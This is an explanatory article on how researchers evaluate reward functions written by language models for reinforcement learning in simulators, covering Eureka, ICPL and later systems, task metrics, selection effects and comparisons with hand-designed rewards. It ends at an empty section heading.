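# Evaluating reward functions written by language models: task success and agreement with human preferences in simulation

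## How language models write reward functions, and what there is to evaluate

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action and adjusting it to earn as much reward as possible. In robotics, games and driving research, much of this training happens in simulators, where a robot can fall over repeatedly without being damaged. Experts have traditionally written the function that computes the reward, but since about 2023 researchers have also used large language models to write it as computer code from a description of the task. Researchers can evaluate the code, the behaviour that results from training, or the procedure that found the code. A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others.

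### States, actions, returns and policies

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) give the usual five-part formal description in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*. The state describes the situation at one moment. For a simulated robot hand, the state is the angles of the hand's joints and the position and rotation of the object it holds. An action is what the agent does next, here a set of motor commands. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and in a simulator the physics engine serves as this function. The reward function returns a number for each step. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

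The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. One recorded sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the trajectories that the policy produces:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. Training is guided only by the return, so if toppling forwards earns a higher return than walking, a successful training run produces an agent that topples forwards.

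The simplest reward depends only on the outcome. A robot arm that has to open a drawer gets 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward. An untrained arm moving at random may never open the drawer, so every attempt earns 0 and the rewards give no basis for preferring one attempt to another. A dense reward adds step-by-step guidance, such as a little more reward as the gripper nears the handle. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of methods that write rewards automatically, describes the choice as a trade-off. A sparse reward can match the designer's intent but come too rarely to learn from, while added guidance speeds up learning but may teach the agent behavior the designer never wanted.

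### Why experts find dense rewards hard to write

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error, and 89% regarded their rewards as sub-optimal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports similar practice in driving research, based on researchers' own accounts of how they designed the rewards in eight publications. In all eight cases, they followed some version of the same routine. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, observed its behavior, changed the weights or the terms, and trained again until the policy seemed satisfactory.

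Reward design is difficult partly because people think about single moments, while the algorithm adds up rewards over whole trajectories. Booth and colleagues found that experts typically weigh how good each state and action is relative to the others, and that this habit leads to badly designed rewards. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for every step the agent spends beside the goal and 10 points for reaching it, which ends the run. That ordering is sensible for any single step, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that stays beside the goal forever collects a return of 100, ten times what it gets for finishing.

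Designers also check a reward only in the training scenarios they have thought of, and it can produce the wrong behaviour when the agent later meets a new one, such as a new type of terrain (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017, *Inverse Reward Design*). Some goals are hard to write down at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is not clear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, although anyone can see whether the egg came out right.

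All of these difficulties remain when a language model writes the reward function, but the model can write a dozen plausible versions in the time an expert needs to revise one.

### The reward design problem

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, one of the first systems to use a language model this way, state the problem formally, building on a definition that Singh, Lewis and Barto published in 2010. A reward design problem consists of:

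- a world model M, that is, the states, actions and transitions without any reward;
- a space of possible reward functions;
- a training algorithm A, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy A(R);
- a task metric F, which gives any policy a score (Ma and colleagues call it the fitness function).

The designer seeks the reward function R that maximises F(A(R)). In Eureka's version, R is a program and the task is described in a sentence or two of ordinary language.

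R does not have to resemble F. The designer can use F only to score a finished policy, and any R that leads the agent to a high score will do. The score F(A(R)) also depends on the training algorithm A. The same reward function can produce a good policy under one set of training settings and a poor one under another, so the score measures the reward and the training together.

All this assumes a task metric F, and nobody has one for "making a humanoid jump like a real human", a task in *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). ICPL (In-Context Preference Learning) uses people's choices between videos to guide the language model. Its formal problem replaces F with a set of preferences, each a pair of trajectories of which the first is better. A policy satisfies a preference if it is more likely to produce the better trajectory than the worse one, and the designer seeks the reward function R whose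 trained policy A(R) satisfies the whole set as far as possible. The procedure used in practice is looser than this definition. A person watches videos of six trained policies and picks the best and the worst, and the two reward functions behind them go back to the language model as examples. A set of preferences covers only behaviour that somebody has compared, whereas a task metric can score any policy.

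### One round of Eureka's search

Eureka used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. In each round, GPT-4 receives the part of the simulator's source code that shows which variables exist, with any reward function removed, and a task description, which can be as short as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible". It then writes 16 reward functions independently. Some crash, but Ma and colleagues found that, on every task they tried, the first 16 included at least one that ran.

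Eureka then trains a policy on each working candidate using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm). It scores every policy with the task metric and keeps the reward function whose policy scored best.

GPT-4 cannot tell from a score alone what to change in a reward function. Eureka therefore requires each function to output its individual components as well as their total, and records every component's value at intervals during training, alongside the task metric. It gives GPT-4 these figures as text, together with the best candidate's code and some general advice. Under this advice, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, and rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training. If one component is much larger than the rest, GPT-4 should rescale it to a suitable range. Ma and colleagues call this feedback reward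 reflection. GPT-4 then writes 16 new candidates for the next round.

A search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five independent searches per task, training as many as 400 policies to produce one final reward function. Training this many is useful because candidates from a single prompt can differ greatly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents a Eureka round, with eight candidates instead of 16, on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The best reward function produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst produced one that never succeeded, so a single generated reward function is weak evidence about the model that wrote it.

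### A reward function, term by term

One of Eureka's tasks has a simulated five-fingered hand turn an object to a target orientation. The reward function from the second round of a search is short enough to read whole. In condensed notation it runs:

```
d        = abs(dot(q, g) - 1) / 2
rotation = exp(-20 * d)
spin     = exp(-10 * (w - 5)) if w > 5 else 0
reward   = rotation - spin
```

Here q is the object's current orientation, g is its target orientation, and w is the speed at which it spins. Both orientations are quaternions, which encode a rotation in space as four numbers.

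The first line measures the mismatch, d, between the object's orientation and the target. The dot product of two identical quaternions is 1, so d is 0 when the orientations match. The second line turns d into a reward that is 1 for a perfect match and falls quickly as d grows, at a rate set by the factor 20. An object about 52 degrees off has d = 0.05 and gets a reward of 0.37. This term is flawed because two quaternions, q and −q, represent every orientation. If the target is stored as q and the simulator reports −q for a perfectly turned object, d is 1 and the reward is almost 0.

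GPT-4 added the third line in the second round and described it as a penalty for large angular velocities. But above the threshold of 5, the penalty shrinks as speed increases. It is close to 1 just above the threshold, below 0.01 at a speed of 5.5, and about 0.00005 at 6, so the agent receives almost no penalty when an object spins very fast.

The first-round policy, trained with the rotation term alone, reached 9.29 on the task metric, which counts consecutive successful turns. The policy trained with the faulty penalty added still scored higher, at 10.43. Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during the search, and a single run of each cannot show whether the new term helped or the difference was due to chance. In the first round, the average rotation reward stayed at a little over 0.3 after the first checkpoint while the count of successes climbed from under 1 to nearly 9, so the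 reward an agent collects does not necessarily track how well it does the task.

### The code, the policy and the search

One way to evaluate a reward function is to read its code, as above. This requires no training run and can reveal flaws such as a penalty that drops to zero where it should apply. It cannot show whether the flaw matters, since the agent may rarely enter the affected states. Another way is to run the code on recorded trajectories and see which ones score higher.

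Evaluating the policy means running A(R) in the simulator, scoring it and watching it. This gives the most direct evidence about behaviour, but the result also depends on the training algorithm, its settings and chance. A poor policy may come from a sound reward function that the algorithm failed to optimise.

A claim about a search method, such as "Eureka writes better rewards than people do", is broader still. Testing it requires many tasks, repeated searches and equal budgets, because a method that trains 400 policies has more chances to find a good one than a method that trains 40. The information available to the method also matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* separates supervised methods, which use the benchmark's score during the search, from unsupervised ones, which do not and may, for example, have a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as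 text) rate video frames instead. Eureka is supervised because it selects reward functions using the same metric that later measures its success. Ma and colleagues train five new policies on the final reward function, which guards against a lucky run but not against problems the metric doesn't measure.

### Did it do the task, and did it behave as people wanted?

A metric can miss things a person would notice, as a further experiment by Ma and colleagues shows. They replaced the automatic statistics with a person's written comments, and the task was to make a simulated humanoid run. The first policy moved in what the observer called a "forward squat jump". After a correction, the legs alternated but the torso hung very low, which the observer called a "duck walk". The next policy hopped on one foot. All three policies move the body forwards, and Eureka's metric for the humanoid task is forward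 progress, so it gives a hop and a run different scores only if one is faster.

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, call the difference between the behaviour a user intended and the behaviour the policy learned the behavioural gap. Their example is a four-legged robot that, told to trot, pulls itself along on its front legs and drags the hind ones, and earns a high reward for forward motion. They define the gap for a reward function r and a task T as

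Δ(r; T) = E[ d(τ, T) ]

where τ is a trajectory from the policy trained on r, and d is the discrepancy between that trajectory and what the user had in mind. The definition is tidy, but d lives in the user's head. Nobody can compute it, so a study has to estimate it by asking people, or by asking a model in their place. The same paper therefore reports task metrics and alignment scores separately. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* draws a similar line with human raters, who judged *completion* (was the task achieved?) apart from *naturalness* (was it achieved the way the rater expected?).

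Christiano and colleagues noted that if a known reward function generates the preferences, one can score the agent by that function. Otherwise, one can only state the goal in plain language and have a person judge how well the agent meets it. Many preference studies take the first approach and compute preference labels from a task metric or a hand-designed reward, because simulated preferences are free of noise and cost nothing to collect. But labels computed from distance covered contain no information about gait, so they can show that a method learns from comparisons but not whether people would like the outcome.

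### Kinds of evidence

Most published evidence concerns trained policies. The main exception is *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which compares a person's preferences over trajectories with those the reward function implies. The paper warns in its broader-impact statement that the resulting score may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. The table shows what each kind of evidence involves and which question it can help answer.

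| Evidence | What researchers do | What they judge | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Train a policy and score it with the task metric | The policy | Did it do the task? |
| Comparison with a hand-designed reward | Train on both rewards and compare the scores | The reward together with its training; over many tasks, the search method | Did it do the task better than with an expert's reward? |
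| Retesting under changed conditions | Alter the environment or the training set-up and measure again | The reward or the policy | Does the earlier answer hold elsewhere? |
| Agreement on rankings | Compare a person's ranking of recorded trajectories with the reward function's | The reward code | Does the reward favour the behaviour people want? |
| Human judges | Show people videos of trained policies and collect ratings or choices | The policy | Both, as far as a video shows what matters |
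| Model judges | Put the same questions to a language or vision-language model | The policy | Both, as far as the model agrees with people |

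## Training a policy and measuring task success

The most common way to evaluate a generated reward function is to train a policy on it and measure how well that policy does the task. The measured success depends on the reward function, but also on what the metric checks, how many policies the researchers trained and which of them they counted.

### One experiment from start to finish

The researchers first fix the simulator, the training algorithm, its settings and the amount of training, so that only the reward varies. Ma and colleagues use Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a robot at once on graphics processors, and keep the benchmark's PPO settings for each task unchanged. Those settings were tuned to make the hand-designed rewards work well. Ma and colleagues suspect that this is why policies trained on Eureka's rewards improve less smoothly than those trained on the hand-designed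 ones.

Next, the researchers train a policy on the candidate reward function. Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the policy's initial parameters and the chance events in the simulator. Runs with the same reward function but different seeds can produce quite different policies. At regular intervals, the researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints.

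Finally, they score the policy with the task metric, averaged over the parallel copies of the robot. This score doesn't include the candidate reward, so all candidates are measured on the same scale. Returns from different reward functions can't be compared directly, because multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies every return by ten without changing which behaviour is best.

### What a task metric counts

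The benchmark's builders supply the metrics along with the tasks. These are some of the ones that Ma and colleagues use:

| Task | Task metric |
|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | How long the pole stays up |
| Hover a quadcopter near a fixed point | Minus the distance to the point |
| Make a four-legged robot follow speed commands | Minus the sum of its velocity errors |
| Make a humanoid run as fast as possible | Forward progress per step |
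| Open a cabinet door with a robot arm | 1 if the door is open past a threshold, otherwise 0 |
| Turn an object in one hand to a series of targets | Number of consecutive successes, each with a rotation error below 0.1 radians |
| Throw an object from one hand to another | 1 if the object is within 0.03 of its target, otherwise 0 |

Some of these metrics have a ceiling. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, every method scores 499 on pole balancing, so the scores on that task cannot distinguish a good method from a poor one. The count of consecutive successes has a higher ceiling, and a small improvement in reliability can raise it a lot because one failure ends the streak.

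A metric can also check less than the task description asks for. In one two-handed task, the robot must pour water from a kettle into a bucket, with small balls standing in for the water. The metric returns 1 when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. It does not count the balls, so a policy that holds a full kettle upright beside the bucket could get a perfect score. In another task, two hands push two blocks, each to its own goal. The metric returns 1 if both blocks arrive, 0.5 if only the left one does, and 0 if only the right one does. Nothing in the task description explains the difference. A task metric is code, like a reward function, and can contain the same kinds of mistake.

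### From checkpoints to a published score

A single experiment produces many scores, and researchers have to reduce them to one. For each final reward function R, Ma and colleagues train five policies with different seeds, take the best of 10 checkpoints in each run, and average the five results:

score(R) = (1/5) Σᵢ maxⱼ F(πᵢⱼ)

where πᵢⱼ is checkpoint j of run i, and F is the task metric. Suppose a run reaches 80% success at its sixth checkpoint and has dropped to 30% by the end of training. It contributes 80% to the average. That is reasonable if the user can save the policy at its peak, and every method gets the same 10 checkpoints, but the score hides unstable training.

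The headline results also take a second maximum, using the best of Eureka's five searches for each task. Ma and colleagues average over the searches in only one experiment, where they remove the written feedback on reward components. They explain that the average reveals more than the maximum about how the language model's behaviour changes.

In ICPL, Yu and colleagues score each reward function by its best checkpoint, each iteration by the best of its 6 reward functions, each experiment by the best of its 5 iterations, and the task by the best of 5 experiments. The published number is therefore the highest checkpoint score from 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 training runs.

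Yu and colleagues also publish the standard deviation over the five experiments, which shows how far the maximum can be from an ordinary result. On the task where a four-legged robot follows speed commands, ICPL's final score is −0.007, almost perfect, with a standard deviation of 0.35. With a spread that large, at least one of the five scores must be below −0.6. On the cabinet task, the final score is 0.9999 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so at least one experiment ended with a success rate below 0.57, a result that someone who ran ICPL only once could have got.

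### Averages that resist outliers

One or two exceptional runs can dominate an ordinary mean, so Ma and colleagues add two other summary statistics, following *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021).

The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. For example, if eight runs have success rates of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the maximum is 1 and the mean is 0.31, but the interquartile mean is 0.15, which is much closer to what most of the runs achieved.

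The probability of improvement is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks. With five runs per method, there are 25 pairs to compare on each task. This measure doesn't depend on the metric's scale, so a single huge win cannot dominate it, but it doesn't measure how large the wins are.

Ma and colleagues compute both over 100 runs, five for each of 20 two-handed tasks, and Eureka outperforms the other methods on both. However, all 100 of Eureka's runs use reward functions that a search had already selected. The confidence intervals cover the variation between training runs and don't show how good a typical generated reward function is.

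### The best of many candidates

Suppose a language model writes reward functions that work one time in ten. The probability that at least one of 16 works is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

If one in ten of a model's reward functions works, a search that tries all 16 and keeps the best will usually succeed, but a user who asks for only one will get a failure nine times out of ten. With 512 candidates, the search will find a working reward function 99% of the time even if only one in a hundred works. A best-of-many score therefore measures how well the search performs and is a poor guide to what the model usually writes.

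When scores are noisy, picking the highest one also favors lucky runs. Suppose 30 candidates, the number used in one ICPL experiment, all produce policies with an average success rate of 50%, and chance adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The expected maximum of 30 draws is about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will score around 70%. If the researchers train on it again, they should expect 50%. For 150 draws, the expected maximum is a little over 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

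Real candidates do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If quality varies with standard deviation σ_q and chance adds noise with standard deviation σ_n, both normally distributed, the share of the lead that should survive retraining is

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_n²)

Suppose 30 reward functions have true success rates averaging 50%, and that both the true rates and the measurement noise are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The function that scores highest during the search will average about 79% then and about 64% when measured again, because about half of its lead over the mean came from noise.

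Settings tuned on a few random seeds can perform worse on new ones. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) tuned a logic-problem solver on a single problem, so that only the random seeds differed between tuning and testing. When the tuning program tried each configuration on one seed, it found configurations that scored very well on that seed but lost their advantage on new ones. In reinforcement learning, *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports that the best training settings found for one simple control task did more than four times worse on unseen seeds. Scoring each setting on several seeds can reduce the problem, but in those experiments, using more than three generally made the final results worse because the search became harder. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024)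 simulated 10,000 experiments and found that their conclusions varied more when settings were chosen using three seeds than when they were chosen using 100.

These studies tuned settings rather than reward functions, but a reward search has the same structure. Luck matters most when each candidate gets only one training run, as in Eureka's search.

The remedy is to train again with the winning reward function, on seeds that weren't used to choose it, and to report all of those runs. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates tuning seeds from evaluation seeds for this reason. The five new runs behind each of Eureka's final scores remove most of the luck from the search. Some can return if Ma and colleagues then pick the best of the five searches by these new averages. Averaging five runs cuts the standard deviation to 45% of a single run's. If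 the five searches are equally good, the highest average lies about 1.2 of these smaller standard deviations above the mean, or roughly half the standard deviation of a single run.

ICPL's final task score comes from the training runs in its search, with no retraining. As a control, Yu and colleagues generate the same number of reward functions without any feedback and take the maximum scores in the same way. The control scores 8.31 on the humanoid task against ICPL's 9.23, and 9.48 on one of the hand-rotation tasks against 13.23. Both methods benefit equally from selection, so the difference is a fairer estimate of what the feedback adds. The humanoid difference is smaller than the control's standard deviation of 1.63 and could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues ran a similar check with 32 first-attempt reward functions, which did worse on average than two rounds of Eureka's search with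 16 candidates each.

### Selecting and reporting on the same metric

Retraining cannot correct a fault in the metric, and Eureka's results are scores on the same metric that guided the search.

The kettle task shows how a success metric can mislead. Suppose one reward function produces a policy that pours the water and brings the spout close enough to the bucket 60% of the time, while another produces a policy that holds the spout beside the bucket 95% of the time and never pours. The search keeps the second. Five new training runs confirm its 95% success rate, which is then published. The statistics are sound, but the policy doesn't do the task. A larger search makes this outcome more likely because it gives the language model more chances to write a reward function whose policy meets the metric without doing the task.

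A held-out metric would help detect such cases. This is a second measure of the same task that the search never uses to select candidates or write feedback. For the kettle, it could be the number of balls in the bucket at the end. For the running humanoid, it could be how often the robot falls or how upright its torso is. If both metrics improve from round to round, the policies are probably getting better at the task. If only the selection metric improves, the search is probably exploiting it.

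The second metric is useful only while it is not used in the search. Researchers who adjust their method after seeing its results, then rerun the search, have started to select on it. The metric also covers only the failures its author thought of, so it can detect a neglected kettle but not every behaviour that a person would object to.

### How two papers from 2026 report their results

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organizes the search for reward functions as a tree. Each node holds a reward function and its training results, and the language model develops new candidates from the promising nodes. The paper compares this method with two others, including Eureka, and allows each method 80 reward functions per task in Isaac Gym and 512 on harder two-handed tasks. It trains policies on each final reward function with five seeds not used in the search, and reports the mean and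 standard deviation of the best-checkpoint scores.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, build reward functions as weighted sums of reusable components, which the system keeps and improves from one round to the next. They run three searches, each with nine rounds of three candidates, for a total of 81 training runs, and keep the best reward function from the three searches. During the search, each policy trains for 3,000 epochs (cycles of collecting data and updating the policy). For the final evaluation, they train policies from scratch for 20,000 epochs with five seeds.

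| Work | Candidates trained per task | New runs for the winner | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 400, in five searches | 5 | Mean of best checkpoints, from the best search |
| Yu and colleagues | 150, in five experiments | None | Highest checkpoint of all, with the standard deviation over experiments |
| Gao and colleagues | 80 or 512 | 5, on new seeds | Mean of best checkpoints, with standard deviation |
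| Liu and colleagues | 81, in three searches | 5, with longer training | Mean and standard deviation |

The newer papers report more about the spread between runs, which can be large. On one hand-rotation task, MLREF's final reward function scores 11.75 consecutive successes with a standard deviation of 9.69. With five runs, the best and worst must differ by at least 17 successes, even though they use the same reward function and settings. A single run would therefore have been almost worthless as evidence. These standard deviations measure variation across training runs on one reward function, not how much the result would change if the whole search ran again and found a different one.

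Liu and colleagues also saw signs of the selection effect when they removed parts of MLREF and repeated the search on three tasks. The reduced versions frequently found reward functions that scored well during the search but worse in the final evaluation, while the full version's best candidate stayed the best. They interpret this as overfitting. But training also lasts almost seven times as long in the final evaluation, so some candidates may have lost their lead because they sped up learning early on and then stopped helping.

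A single task can dominate an average over tasks. MLREF reports a 25.2% improvement over the best competitor on seven Isaac Gym tasks, using human-normalised scores, which are 0 for the benchmark's sparse reward and 1 for its hand-designed reward. On the cabinet task, policies trained with these two rewards succeed only 4% and 11% of the time. Normalising therefore divides each method's gain over the sparse reward by 0.07, and MLREF's success rate of 0.997 becomes a score of almost 14. Its score on every other task is at most 3. Without the cabinet task, the averages are 1.64 for Eureka, 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent, so MLREF no longer has the highest average.

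Readers also cannot directly compare scores from different papers. On the task of making a four-legged "ant" run forwards, Eureka scores 5.77 in Gao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, 10.86 in Yu and colleagues' with GPT-4, and 12.35 in Liu and colleagues' with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The language models, candidate budgets and scoring rules all differ, and Liu and colleagues chose their own training length. We cannot tell from the published figures how much each of these differences matters, but together they can double the score of one method on one task.

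### Code that runs, training speed and cost

Some generated reward functions crash before training begins, and the share that runs is a simple measure of how well a language model writes code for a given simulator. This share is usually hard to work out from the search papers. Eureka reports that every first batch of 16 contained at least one function that ran, but this is weak evidence of a high share, because a model whose code ran only one time in five would still produce at least one such function in 97% of batches.

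Other systems repair or replace the failures. ICPL generates new functions until it has six that run. RF-Agent sends the error message back to the language model for correction, but the corrected code may no longer match the model's original plan. Both approaches save training time, but they hide the failure rate unless the researchers record it separately. How a system handles failures also affects comparisons with other systems. When Yu and colleagues changed Eureka to replace broken functions, its results improved on the harder tasks, where it had often had few candidates to train.

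Code that runs can of course still reward the wrong thing, as the hand-rotation reward with the faulty spin penalty did.

Training speed is a second supplementary measure. Researchers plot the task metric against the number of simulation steps and compare how soon the curves rise. On average over the 20 two-handed tasks, Eureka's rewards lead to faster learning than the hand-designed ones, and Gao and colleagues show a similar advantage for RF-Agent over Eureka on their two-handed tasks. Faster learning saves compute, but it does not guarantee a better final policy. A search that trains each candidate only briefly will tend to favour reward functions that produce early gains, even if a slower one would produce a better policy with longer training.

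Computing time matters because a method can get a higher score by trying more candidates. One Eureka search takes less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, and the reported results use five searches per task. A full ICPL experiment takes less than a day on one A100, but the person giving feedback has to wait several hours between rounds while new policies train. RF-Agent takes an average of 9 hours per Isaac Gym task and 40 hours per two-handed task on four RTX 3090 cards.

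Nearly all the computing goes into training policies, and very little into running the language model. On the ant task, Gao and colleagues paid $0.32 for RF-Agent's calls to the model and $0.18 for Eureka's, since RF-Agent's prompts contain more of the search history. They acknowledge that RF-Agent does not reduce the number of training runs.

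## Comparisons with hand-designed rewards

A task score is hard to judge by itself. If a simulated hand turns an object correctly 12 times in a row, the reader still needs to know how well it would have done with an ordinary reward function. Robotics benchmarks offer a comparison because the researchers who built the tasks also wrote dense rewards for them. Studies of generated rewards usually train policies on these hand-designed rewards too, and several conclude that the language model's rewards work better than the experts'. The size of the improvement depends heavily on how the researchers average the scores and how many attempts the model and the experts each had.

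### The human-normalised score

Metrics such as distance, success rate and number of turns have different units. To put them on one scale, Ma and colleagues use the human-normalised score:

score = (Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each term is the task-metric score of a trained policy. The Method policy was trained on the generated reward, the Human policy on the hand-designed reward, and the Sparse policy on the task metric itself. As in the previous section, 0 corresponds to the Sparse policy's score, and 1 normally corresponds to the Human policy's score.

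If Sparse is 2, Human is 5 and Method is 8, the score is (8 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 2.0, so the generated reward improved on the sparse one by twice as much as the expert's did. If Sparse is 2, Human is 2.1 and Method is 2.5, the score is (2.5 − 2) / (2.1 − 2) = 5.0. The method's lead over the expert is only 0.4 points instead of 3, but its normalised score is more than twice as high because the expert's reward barely improved on the sparse one. In an average over many tasks, this result counts as much as five tasks on which the method equals the expert.

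The highest possible score also varies from task to task. Gao and colleagues publish the Human and Sparse scores for seven Isaac Gym tasks. On the task where a four-legged robot follows speed commands, the hand-designed reward leaves an error of only 0.03, so a perfect policy would get a normalised score of 1.01. A perfect policy would get 1.06 on the quadcopter task and 13.7 on the cabinet task, where the denominator is very small.

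That cabinet score is also very uncertain. Its denominator is the gap between the success rates of the hand-designed reward (11%) and the sparse one (4%). Each rate is an average of five runs, with standard deviations of 7 and 8 percentage points respectively, so the gap of 7 points has a standard error of about 5. RF-Agent's success rate of 79% gives a normalised score of 10.7, but the score would be about 6 if the true gap were 12 points and about 37 if it were 2.

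The absolute value in the formula makes the normalized score misleading when the sparse reward outperforms the hand-designed one. With Sparse at 5 and Human at 4, a policy that matches Human gets −1, and a policy that scores 5.5, better than both, gets only 0.5.

Because a few tasks had extreme scores, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before computing their headline average. This stops a single task from dominating the average, but it also counts any result worse than the sparse reward's as 0.

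### Eureka's results in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with GPT-4 on 29 tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which two robot hands work together. They report that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

The 83% includes ties. Ma and colleagues report in their results section that Eureka matched or exceeded the experts' hand-designed rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 in total. Eureka did worse on the other five. Ma and colleagues do not state how many of the 24 were outright wins, but pole balancing was probably a tie because its maximum score is easy to reach.

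The result also held on a humanoid task in MuJoCo, a different simulator, where the code presents the robot's state quite differently. Eureka's reward produced a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, Eureka's scores fell but still matched or exceeded those of the expert-written rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks.

On both benchmarks, Eureka's average score was below that of the hand-designed rewards after the first round, even though it had already picked the best of 16 candidates, and it overtook them only in later rounds. The feedback on reward components contributed much of the improvement. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task metric during training, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the tasks with more joints to control. The comparison therefore supports a claim about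 GPT-4 with repeated training runs and detailed logs, but it does not show that GPT-4's first attempt is usually better than an expert's finished reward.

Eureka's other baseline was Language to Rewards (L2R), a 2023 method by Wenhao Yu, Nimrod Gileadi and colleagues. L2R calls a language model twice. The first call fills in a template that describes the desired motion, and the second turns that description into code that uses reward terms a person has programmed in advance. Ma and colleagues had to write the templates and terms for their own benchmarks, and copied the terms from the hand-designed rewards where they could. They gave L2R five runs of 16 samples per task.

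L2R did about as well as the others on simple tasks such as pole balancing, but fell far behind on tasks with many joints. One of its rewards for the running humanoid included many of the terms the experts used, but L2R had no way to adjust how they worked together. That reward gave equal weight to a target torso height, a target speed and a heading, and got a normalised score of 0.0.

### Starting from the expert's reward

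Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka starting from the hand-designed reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. They chose several two-handed tasks, including some where the experts had done better than Eureka and some where they had done worse. This version beat both the hand-designed reward and the original Eureka on every one of these tasks. They suggest that experts generally know which quantities matter but are less good at building a reward from them.

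The hand-designed reward for the kettle task fits this explanation. For each hand, it sums the distances from the five fingertips to the handle that hand should hold, and it subtracts both sums from the reward. Another term rewards moving the spout towards the bucket, but only while both sums are below 0.7. In the training run that GPT-4 received as feedback, the left hand's sum averaged 0.88, so the spout term was probably inactive most of the time. The policy almost never succeeded. The expert had picked sensible quantities, but the threshold kept the agent from learning much from the spout term.

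After one round of Eureka, the success rate on this task rose from 11% to 91%. The kettle metric does not account for the water, so neither figure measures how often the robot poured any.

This experiment makes it harder to compare people with language models as reward designers. If Eureka does better when it starts from an expert's reward, the expert has contributed something useful that GPT-4 did not find alone within the same search. The experiment also shows that a poor hand-designed reward may need only a small repair, which its author might also have made with the same training logs.

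### Are the generated rewards new ideas?

A language model might reproduce rewards from its training data. To check for this, Ma and colleagues took the states and actions from each Eureka training run on the Isaac Gym tasks, computed both Eureka's reward and the hand-designed reward at every step, and measured the Pearson correlation between them. The correlation is 1 if the two rewards rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises.

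Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards but still produced better policies. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks, and in a few cases it was negative. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that Eureka's rewards are novel. They suggest that experts' rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for different, better ones. They also suggest that the negatively correlated rewards may reflect design principles that run counter to human intuition.

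The low correlations make it unlikely that the language model simply copied the hand-designed rewards. The claim about new design principles has less support, as the code of two negatively correlated rewards shows.

One of the rewards written by a language model is for opening a cabinet drawer. It has a correlation of −0.30 with the hand-designed reward and a normalised score of 11.98. Its main term is exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. This term is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,440 at the success threshold of 0.39, while the other two terms, for moving the gripper to the handle and grasping it, never exceed 1. In effect, the reward favours opening the drawer as far as possible. This may be a better choice than the expert's, but it is not counterintuitive.

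The other turns an object in a robot hand, with a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45. Its rotation term contains a mistake similar to the one in the hand-rotation reward discussed earlier, because it treats the two quaternions that stand for the same orientation differently. With d as the dot product of the current and target quaternions, the term is

exp(−0.5 × min(d, 1 − d))

The term gives a perfect match a reward of 1 if d is 1, but 1.65 if d is −1. An object half a turn from the target has d = 0 and also gets 1. The term can still guide learning, because from almost any orientation the reward rises along a path to one of the two matching quaternions. But it ranks many states differently from a reward based on the angle between the object and its target.

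The same function has an odd rule for the fingers. A fingertip 0.05 from the object's centre contributes 0.61 to an average, while one more than 0.1 away contributes 1, although the function then also applies a fixed penalty because not every finger is close. These quirks could lower the correlation without adding any useful idea. Pearson correlation is also sensitive to harmless changes in a reward's shape, so a low value does not establish that two rewards encourage different behaviour.

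### Newer comparisons on the same benchmarks

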